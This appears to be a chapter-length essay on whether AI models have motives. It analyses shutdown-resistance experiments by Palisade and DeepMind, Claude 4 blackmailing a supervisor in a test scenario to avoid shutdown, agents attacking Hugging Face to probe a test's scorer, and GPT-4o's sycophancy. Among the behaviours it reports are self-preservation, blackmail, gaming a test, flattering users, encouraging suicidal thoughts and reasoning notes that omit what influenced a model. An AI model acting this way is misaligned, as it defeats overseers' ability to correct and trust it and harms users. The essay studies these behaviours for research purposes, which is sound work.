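Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a few maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that their machine was about to shut down, which would leave the task unfinished. Some prevented the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

Wanting to survive would explain why the models blocked their shutdown, but so would caring only about finishing their sums. (To say that a model "wanted" something is to take Dennett's intentional stance towards it, and does not imply that it felt anything.) As with Tom's and Ben's outbursts, we learn more about the motive from what made the blocking more or less frequent than from how often it happened overall.

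### How often the models resisted

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, which varied widely between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) singles out the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. When nobody had told them to allow a shutdown, they resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

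The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. When they put it in the user's message, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5. Grok 4 was much less responsive.

| Instruction in the user's message | How often Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | Between 88% and 95% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

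Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, even though these normally carry more authority. Some models interfered with their shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot repeated part of Palisade's experiment with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The system prompt asked the model to allow a shutdown even if it had not completed the task. Under this instruction, o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000 trials and about 15 per cent of the participant's 100, so the behaviour was not peculiar to Palisade's runs.

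All the models named here date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Four motives that fit

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, as most people do, whether or not survival is useful for anything else.

A model might instead value survival as a means to some other goal. Philosophers have long argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can do little towards the goal afterwards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a version of this in 2024. As Thorstad explains the proof, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects from running to what it expects from shutting down.

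One of the assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with its off switch, only about what happens as a result. This assumption fails for a model that minds disobeying an order not to interfere. Thorstad also points out that an agent can have several goals, and that survival may help with one and conflict with another. His dog picks up disgusting things on walks and drops them when he asks. The dog would rather eat them, but may still prefer to drop them once told to. A model could likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once it is clearly told to.

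A third possibility is that the model blocks the shutdown only because it would prevent the model from finishing its task. The model would then have no reason to keep running after it submitted its answers.

Finally, the model may be trying to do as it is told without knowing which instruction takes priority. The user has asked it to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from solving them.

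These motives lead to different predictions about what a model will do when circumstances change.

| Motive | Told that shutdown comes first | No task remains | Told it will never run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for its own sake | Resists | Resists | Resists more |
| Survival as a means to goals beyond the task | Resists | Resists | Resists more, unless a successor will pursue the same goals |
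| Finishing the task | Resists, unless obeying matters more | Complies | No difference |
| Unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies | No difference |

In the first two rows, the model's wish to survive is stronger than its tendency to follow instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model could have a weak wish to survive and still comply every time.

### What happened when the circumstances changed

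In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work ran its own version of the experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted the model as compliant only if it went along with the shutdown immediately. Each figure below comes from 1,000 trials.

| Situation | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | 7% |
| The same, but the user had asked it to allow a shutdown | 84% |
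| The user had made clear that shutdown came first | 100% |
| The same, and the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown came after the task was finished | 100% |

Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its results, which the strict standard counted as failing to comply. The 7 per cent compliance rate therefore does not mean that it fought the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of trials. These attempts are good evidence about its motive, as the choice of flower bed was with the gardener. A model that cares about its sums has a reason to submit them before the machine goes off, but a model trying to survive gains nothing by doing so.

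The last row of the table shows that when no task remained, Gemini did not resist shutdown in any of 1,000 trials, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 trials each. Even if Gemini resisted only once in 300 trials on average, 1,000 trials without a case would be unlikely. This is evidence against a strong wish to survive, which would not disappear once the maths was done.

This resembles MacIntyre's question about what the gardener would do if his digging no longer pleased his wife. Gemini stops blocking its shutdown when we take away the task, so it needed the task as a reason. But a gardener who needs two reasons to dig also stops when he loses one, so Gemini may also have needed the threat to its survival. To rule that out, researchers would have to keep the task and remove the threat. For instance, they could announce that the problem set was about to close but the model would keep running.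 If Gemini tried just as hard to keep the problems open, its own survival probably played no part.

Gemini's compliance when threatened with wiping and replacement is weaker evidence against a wish to survive than it looks. The DeepMind team added the threat to a message that already put shutdown first, so the result shows only that any such wish was too weak to override a clear order. To detect such a wish, we would have to make the same threat while leaving the priorities unclear, and see whether resistance rose. Gemini may also not have believed the threat. In its written reasoning it often treated the situation as a test, and a model that doesn't expect to be deleted has no reason to defend itself.

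The clearer instructions raise the same problem as the gardener's muddy boots and the recipe for C-4, because they changed two things at once. They told Gemini both that shutdown took priority and how to comply. The DeepMind team had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the failures in the second row of the table may therefore have been mistaken attempts to comply.

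Confusion over priorities explains much of what Gemini did, but it explains Grok 4's behaviour less well. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials after the user had specifically told it to allow the shutdown even at the expense of the task, which left little room for confusion. A better explanation is a tendency to finish tasks that is strong enough to outweigh an ordinary instruction but not an emphatic one. This also fits o4-mini, which sometimes resisted even though its instructions covered what to do if a task was unfinished.

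Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported behaviour that is harder to explain in this way. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic gave the models it tested no particular goal and told them that their replacement would share their aims. Most still resorted to blackmail.

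A model that wants to survive only so that it can pursue its goals has little reason to resist shutdown if a successor would pursue the same goals, so this result seems to suggest that the models valued survival for its own sake. But some models wrote that they didn't believe the claim about the successor, and others reasoned that because they had served the company well, losing them must be bad for it. The motive remains unclear, though Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that the scenario shut off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model, so it reveals little about what models would do in ordinary use.

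### What the two teams still dispute

Some readers thought DeepMind's analysis refuted Palisade, but a Palisade researcher replied that the organisation had never claimed the models had a general wish to survive. After talking to one of the DeepMind authors, the researcher reported that both of them thought the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than from such a wish.

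The studies disagree about how completely clear instructions solve the problem. The DeepMind team's wording eliminated resistance in all three models it tested. The BlueDot participant also saw none when using similar wording with o4-mini, but ran only 100 trials, which could miss a true rate of 2 or 3 per cent. Palisade's strongest instruction left some resistance in Grok 4, and some also remained when the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified wording. The DeepMind team does not claim that its own wording would work everywhere.

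The Palisade researcher thought that the exact percentage mattered less than it seemed. With enough effort, people can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and probably one that produces almost any behaviour too, so it matters how hard they had to look. According to the researcher, Palisade saw models resist in about the second thing it tried, and only then explored variations. If that is right, Palisade did not find the behaviour through a long search for an alarming result, though outsiders have only the researcher's account of this.

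People also disagree about whether finishing the task is a different motive from survival as a means, since a model that stays on to finish its sums is surviving as a means to finishing them. Critics of the DeepMind analysis argue that this is what the theory predicted. In their view, a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if it can work out in each new task that it must keep running to succeed. They also doubt that people can foresee and forbid every such behaviour.

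One of the DeepMind authors replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from the user's message, the user can add that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else. If the model has goals of its own that persist across conversations, that instruction may not be enough. This distinction seems right for someone who has to control the model. But the critics have a point about predicting its behavior, because a model with no lasting goal of surviving could still resist shutdown whenever a user gave it an important task without telling it to allow shutdown.

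Thorstad thinks that Palisade's experiments lend little support to the larger claim that it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He argues that the models were not doing anything harmful, that a single task cannot support a general conclusion, and that once the models were clearly told to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen. These are good reasons not to accept the larger claim on the basis of a test with maths problems. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the finding itself, since three models resisted most of the time when no one had told them not to.

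### Whether a model's written reasoning counts as testimony

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to find a way to complete its task, or at least not lose its work. In a third of these trials, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. Gemini failed less often when the user had asked it to allow a shutdown, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures. A member of the DeepMind team compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

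If a person wrote such notes, we would take them as strong evidence of what he wanted. In one way they would be better evidence than his answer to a question, because he would have written them before acting, not to justify himself afterwards. Ryle thought the man with the government job might not be frank about his motive, and a private note written beforehand would ease that worry.

But a model's notes may leave out what influenced it. Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which models received a hint about the answer to a question and often switched to that answer, but mentioned relying on the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. They also cite evidence that when developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

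So a model's failure to mention survival is only weak evidence that survival played no part. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a wish to survive influenced a model, and that models mention a real influence 25 per cent of the time. If the model writes nothing about survival, the probability that the wish influenced it falls only to about 43 per cent. A thousand notes that omit survival would be stronger evidence if the omissions were independent. But if training has taught the model never to mention survival, the other 999 notes add nothing to the first. An expert witness at Sally Clark's trial made a similar mistake when he treated two infant deaths in the same family as independent.

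The notes a model does write are more useful, provided that someone checks them. The DeepMind team read in Gemini's notes that it was worried about its unfinished task, and concluded that it would comply with the shutdown if it knew that the task came second. When the researchers changed the instructions to say this, Gemini complied. It also complied when they removed the conflict by moving the shutdown to the end. These experiments would support their conclusion nearly as well if nobody had seen the notes, but the researchers used the notes to choose which experiments to try.

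This is a reasonable way to treat human testimony too. Anscombe's man at the pump says he only wanted his pay, and we believe him more readily if he does nothing extra to help the poisoners. But we have long experience of when such statements from people are reliable, and we are still learning when they are reliable from models.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, instead judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was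 scored.

One reason is that many agents had little use for stolen answers. They were confident that nobody could solve their tasks in the intended way, and they had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer if it detected that they had cheated, so they had more to gain from learning about the scorer. METR also had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The model classified about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

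METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The model that did the sorting, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself played a small part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The inquiry dealt mainly with a single week and did not cover how the agents came to behave like this in training. METR also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators had to work from records, like the jury in Smith's case, and could not test a motive by changing the circumstances.

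METR had already called for investigations that went further. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents and find out what "motives" lay behind the worst of them and how training produced those motives. It wants independent researchers to lead or review this work, and to be allowed to run the models in similar situations and examine their training data. If researchers had had this access in August, they could have told some agents exactly how the scorer worked and seen whether those agents still took an interest in Hugging Face's data.

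### A warning from research on apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase for a new thing. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think some research on AI models is repeating the mistakes of that period.

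The psychologist Herb Terrace also had hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted what Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs repeatedly begging for an orange. He may have learned only that making a lot of signs eventually brought him food. Washoe's admirers had remembered the impressive cases and not asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

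Summerfield and colleagues criticize studies of whether AI models "scheme", meaning secretly pursue goals that their developers would reject. They say the studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper comparisons, do not specify what would count as scheming, and describe models in language that assumes they are scheming. The researchers compare an anecdote to a single bad call by a tennis player who says a good serve was out. He may be a cheat, or he may have misjudged the ball, and we cannot tell which until we have seen many of his calls.

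The paper that criticized such evidence as anecdotal appeared in July 2025, when Palisade's results were available only as social media posts. That criticism no longer applies to Palisade's results, because Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials with varied instructions and published in a journal. The DeepMind team compared shutdowns that interrupt a task with shutdowns that follow it, which is the most important comparison for identifying the motive.

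Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about alarming cover stories is still partly justified. They imagine a model that has been told to recommend one dessert but has also learned that another is better. Nobody would be frightened if it wavered between the two. They argue that a model that wavers between solving problems and shutting down may be no more remarkable. This would explain why o4-mini usually obeyed but sometimes did not. It explains less well why Grok 4 mostly ignored a direct request to allow a shutdown, or why models blocked shutdown at high rates before anyone had asked them to allow it, when they had only one instruction to follow. Researchers could settle the question with a harmless version of the experiment, such as the one in which the problem set closes and the model keeps running.

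The warning applies more strongly to the attack on Hugging Face. METR had many records, but they all came from one episode, and it had nothing to compare that episode with. An AI model chose many of the striking passages that the investigators read, much as the apes' trainers chose which signs to report. METR acknowledges this risk, but its conclusion is still more plausible than the idea that the agents were trying to steal answers, because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept looking. The 60 per cent figure is much less reliable.

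Summerfield and colleagues also question whether models have motives of their own. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone. On this view, the blackmailing model may have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. But unlike an actor on stage, a model with access to real systems can do real damage while playing a role. To predict what it will do, we need to know which circumstances lead it to take on that role, and whether anything in its behaviour stays the same across roles.

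## When a chatbot's habit of agreeing counts as character

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, a chatbot with about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

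AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. In a person, sycophancy is a character trait that involves a motive, since a sycophant flatters people to get something from them. It is less clear whether GPT-4o had any motive.

### How OpenAI explained the flattery

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, scoring responses with several *reward signals*. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

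OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response. It had no test for sycophancy itself, and user approval is a poor measure of sycophancy because users may like a model that flatters them.

OpenAI's account fits a common theory that people teach models to flatter by rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked this theory in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using three public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate,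 such as when the user was right. So people's preference for agreement seems weaker than the theory suggests, though the study did not include OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

If OpenAI is right about the cause, we know how the model came to agree so much, but we can still ask what motive it had, if any. A boy whose parents smile whenever he agrees with them may grow up eager to please, or he may just get into the habit of saying yes.

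### Four explanations for agreeing

Some definitions of sycophancy include a motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, defines it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. A popular alternative, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes to Sharma and colleagues, covers only behaviour, in which a model gives responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The second definition is more useful here because it leaves the motive open.

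Suppose a chatbot would normally say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but agrees with a user who insists it is Sydney. At least four explanations fit this behavior, and each suggests a different way to stop it.

| Why the chatbot agrees | What should reduce the agreement |
|---|---|
| It is pursuing the user's approval | Hiding its answer from the user |
| It treats the user's view as evidence | Giving it better evidence for another answer |
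| It is playing an agreeable character | Giving it a different character to play |
| Training left it with a regularity that has no aim | Removing whatever sets the regularity off |

Treating the user's view as evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a model starts out 90 per cent sure that Australia's capital is Canberra and gives Sydney the other 10 per cent. If users are three times as likely to name Sydney when it is the capital as when it is not, a user naming Sydney should raise its probability to 25 per cent, and the model should still answer Canberra. If instead a textbook names Sydney, and textbooks are 50 times as likely to do so when it is true, the probability should rise to about 85 per cent. On this explanation, a sycophantic model is right to adjust but gives a user's word a weight closer to a textbook's.

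### When the user cannot see the answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the first two explanations on four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim for a wrong answer. Sometimes the claim came from the user, and sometimes from a third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

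The models followed credible outside sources much more often than they followed the user. The more accurate the researchers said a source was, the more often the models adopted its answer. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's. Someone who only wanted to please the user would have switched to the user's answer.

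The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference to how often the models adopted the user's mistake. Changing the audience is a good test of approval-seeking, much like checking whether a donor gives when nobody will find out. But in both conditions the researchers also told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed much of the reason to please anyone. I would expect even a flatterer to behave better after being told that only the truth counts. The result would be stronger if the researchers had changed the audience without mentioning scoring.

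Another result, however, favours approval as the motive. Bhattacharjee's team sent 14 models 3,298 messages containing claims, many of which needed correction, and measured how often each model failed to challenge a claim when it should have. On average, the models failed 14.0 per cent of the time when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34.2 per cent when the user seemed closed to it. A model that only weighed evidence would have no obvious reason to treat these users differently. But closed-minded users may sound more certain, and a model could take certainty as a sign of knowledge. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models with users who are very sure of themselves but ask to be told if they are wrong.

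So for plain factual questions, over-trusting the user explains the agreement better than seeking approval does. The evidence is more mixed for emotional and personal conversations, where GPT-4o alarmed people most.

### Signs of a motive inside the model

Researchers can read the numbers, called *activations*, that a model computes as it processes text, whereas nobody can look inside a human flatterer's head for a motive. In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic described *persona vectors*, patterns in these numbers that go with a trait. To find one for sycophancy, they took a model's average activations when it was told to be sycophantic and subtracted its average activations when it was told not to be. Adding this difference to the model's activations makes it flatter more, and subtracting it makes it flatter less. The researchers could also use the difference to measure how far a conversation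 or a round of training had pushed the model towards sycophancy.

A persona vector shows that a model has something stable inside it that affects how much it flatters. In Ryle's terms, this is like finding the structure that makes glass brittle. The vector does not show what the flattery is for, because the researchers found it by comparing flattering text with text that did not flatter, without sorting the flattery by motive.

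In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had Gemma-2, a Google model, respond to 948 situations while playing someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. An AI judge that read only the responses identified the right character 57.8 per cent of the time. A simple classifier using the model's activations was right every time from the fourteenth layer onwards.

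This looks like a way to tell motives apart when they produce the same behaviour, but the model had just received instructions describing the character, so the classifier may have been detecting those instructions. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without them, using situations designed to bring out each kind of agreement, and the classifier was still right 96.7 per cent of the time. But it may have been recognising the kind of situation. They also found that deleting the patterns they had identified changed the model's output by less than 7 per cent on their measure. Something inside the model distinguishes the three kinds of agreement, but it may not be what makes the model agree. This is the problem Davidson raised, that someone can have a reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason.

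### Whether the pattern amounts to a trait

A character trait needs a motive that recurs, shows itself in varied ways and responds to the right circumstances.

The agreement recurs, but it also varies with circumstances in ways that differ between models, much like the if-then profiles of the children at the summer camp. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured how often three models abandoned a correct answer under pressure in several languages. A Llama model gave way between 47 and 73 per cent of the time whatever the language, and a GPT model only 21 to 23 per cent on average. A Qwen model gave way mostly in English and least in Japanese, its weakest language, so lack of knowledge alone does not explain when it gave way.

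Whether a chatbot agrees also depends on who the user is. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, the models failed to challenge a bad claim about 7 percentage points more often. The increase was 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini and only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to this particular user. They may have been trying to suit the user, or they may have taken the profile as a sign that the user knew what he was talking about.

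GPT-4o's behaviour also took several forms, including flattery, encouragement of rash plans and agreement with people's dark thoughts. Sycophancy may be several narrower dispositions rather than one trait, as honesty turned out to be in American schoolchildren. Shapira and colleagues found that setting 1,000 carefully chosen weights to zero, out of billions, made two models smaller than GPT-4o less likely to adopt users' factual mistakes, but did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive support for their moral views.

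The same change made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, which bears on whether their habit of agreeing is closer to sycophancy or gullibility. A man who believes whatever his friends, his newspaper and his satnav tell him is gullible rather than sycophantic, even if he agrees with his boss all day. If a model adopts users' mistakes because it gives too much weight to what it reads, its habit is closer to gullibility. Gullibility is a fault in how someone forms beliefs and need not involve any particular motive, so it is not a character trait in the sense used here.

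We would have better grounds for calling a model sycophantic if it agreed with a user's mistake but corrected the same mistake when the user could not see the answer, and if its praise and moral judgements changed in the same way. Nobody seems to have run that test on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

### How models describe themselves

One could also ask the model about its own traits. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tasks that psychologists have linked to the same traits in people. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

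The questionnaire answers were stable and looked sensible, but they were a poor guide to behaviour. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82 per cent of all its links going in that direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68 and 64 per cent, which could still have been chance.

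Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores on the questionnaire rose sharply, but how often they gave way to the user changed little and in no consistent direction.

These results are a reason to distrust a model's description of itself as frank, but they have limits. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its answer to one may not be doing anything wrong. The models are also old, and none of them produced written reasoning before answering. People are not very good at describing their own characters either; Ryle's vain man, for example, would probably answer a questionnaire about vanity inaccurately.

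### How firmly a trained character holds

A trait has to last, and developers have reason to want the traits they train to last. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how well three openly available models kept to the helpful assistant character that their developers had trained into them. They had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations with those of the ordinary assistant. The main difference between roles was how much they resembled the assistant, so they could use that resemblance to track how far a model had moved from its usual character.

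The models stayed assistant-like in conversations about coding and writing, but became less so when a simulated user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, a Llama model encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. We would hesitate to credit a person with a settled character if their last conversation partner could change it this much, although people's moods also depend on the company they keep.

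Lu and colleagues kept a model near its usual character by preventing its activations from straying too far. This cut harmful responses to prompts designed to change its persona by nearly 60 per cent, without making it worse at other tasks. They conclude that training moves a model towards a character but ties it there only loosely.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift even in real coding sessions that ran to thousands of steps. At various points they copied the session and asked the copy a personal question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say in a fresh chat that it had no preferences, but answer "Python" and explain why after the coding session. For 17 of 23 models, replies after the coding session were less like the standard assistant's than replies after meaningless text of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from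 0 to 3.

This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, but their conversations had at most 15 turns, and they measured activations instead of answers to personal questions. The drift Ding and colleagues found is also fairly harmless. It usually appeared early and did not keep growing, and text from unrelated sessions caused about as much drift, so long experience was not gradually turning the models into different characters. A short reminder usually restored the old manner. When a model names a favourite programming language, we learn something about how it talks, but we would need to know much more to conclude that its motives had changed.

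### A character that somebody designed

AI companies write specifications for their chatbots' characters, whereas people acquire theirs without one. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution describing the values and character it wants Claude to have, which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and not to flatter people, and mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules. Anthropic also acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as described.

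A document like this is some evidence about the model's character, as an architect's drawings are evidence about a house. Someone who knew nothing else about Claude should expect it to flatter less than a model whose developer had asked for flattery. But the GPT-4o episode shows how weak such evidence can be. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and its guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company later admitted that qualities like supportiveness can have unintended side effects.

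Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how this can happen. They asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with the schemes. It wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent when they trained it on schemes that favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but it went the same way for all 20.

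The figures from Shapira and colleagues are a reason for similar caution about Claude. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78 per cent. The same company made both models and presumably intended them to have much the same character. Opus 5's lower figure may reflect stubbornness as much as independence, because it adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5.

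A model's agreement with its constitution is very little evidence of its character. A model trained on a description of an honest assistant can repeat the description whether or not it is honest, and the questionnaires have shown how much a model's description of itself can differ from its behavior. Better evidence would come from situations that the training did not cover, especially ones in which an honest model and a model that had only learned to look honest would act differently.

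### How people explain what robots do

Most users never see a chatbot's constitution or activations. They judge it much as they judge a person, and psychologists have studied this kind of judgment with robots. In 2017, Sam Thellman and two colleagues showed 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight actions, performed either by a person or by a humanoid robot. The participants rated how intentional each action was and how plausible they found various explanations of it. Their ratings for the person and the robot were largely similar, but differed in how plausible they found goals and dispositions as explanations, the two kinds at issue with GPT-4o.

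In a 2019 study by Serena Marchesi and colleagues, people chose between mental and mechanical descriptions of scenes with a humanoid robot. On average they leaned slightly towards the mechanical ones. The study showed that people are willing to explain a robot's actions as they would a person's, but it did not show that they believed the robot had a mind, because they were choosing among explanations that the researchers supplied.

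A humanoid body may itself lead people to talk about a robot as if it had a mind. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, use a simulated robot on wheels so that the effect of language can be studied separately. As the robot drives around a bookshop, a language model describes its movements in terms of beliefs and intentions, goals and functions, or mechanical operations. The robot moves identically each time, so if people credit it with more of a mind when it talks about its beliefs, the difference must come from the wording.

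Users have almost only a chatbot's words from which to judge its motives. When a chatbot writes "I love this idea", it praises the idea and gives a motive for the praise in the same sentence. To find out whether it would write the same about a worse idea, the user would have to try several.

### Whether the right pattern is enough for a desire

Suppose a model did pass every test for seeking approval. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it really wanted approval.

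On one view, a chatbot's habit of agreeing is enough to count as character. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses two views of desire, neither of which requires a brain. *Dispositionalism*, the conventional view, holds that a desire is a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy it. *Interpretationism*, which the paper associates with Davidson and Dennett, holds that an agent has the beliefs and desires that make rational sense of its behaviour.

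Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is an agent in a simulated town called Smallville. Its program stores a description of its goals, and a language model plans its days. One of its goals was to hold a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited people around town and asked what they would like to do at the party. Without the goal, it would be hard to say what those conversations had in common. They conclude that on these views the agent wanted to hold a party.

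They make this claim about agents with a memory and plans, and they think a language model on its own cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. So the argument applies less clearly to a chatbot that compliments someone's poem. A chatbot's sycophancy also doesn't show that it wants approval. A dispositionalist would look at what the chatbot does when it has no approval to gain, and on factual questions it so far seems to behave in much the same way.

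Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggest instead, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that we should not take the character's wants for the model's own. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model that claims to have thought of an object may not be committed to it, as a person who had thought of one would be. If we ask the model to reveal the object, then return to the same point in the game and ask again, it may name something else that also fits all its earlier answers.

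On this view, GPT-4o played a flatterer because training had made that role more likely. Its flattery would be evidence about the role, but not much evidence about any player behind it. The role-play view explains well why models drift and why a paragraph of instructions can change their manner. But a dispositionalist can reply that if a model plays the same role in almost every conversation, that pattern is all there is to wanting. The dispute depends partly on how consistently models play the same role, which Lu, Ding and their colleagues have begun to measure.

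Others use words like "wants" only because they help with prediction. Ding and colleagues treat character this way, defining drift as a change in how a model responds without assuming that the model has a lasting identity. Dennett goes further and holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well really is a believer. Even someone who cares only about prediction has to choose the right motive, because "it wants to please me" and "it believes what I tell it" lead to different expectations about what a chatbot will do when a user's claim contradicts a textbook.

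None of this settles whether a model is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of desire don't require consciousness. They argue that if intelligent aliens landed tomorrow, we could probably work out what the aliens believed and wanted while still being unsure whether they felt anything. Some philosophers, however, hold that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system that cannot feel anything cannot want anything.
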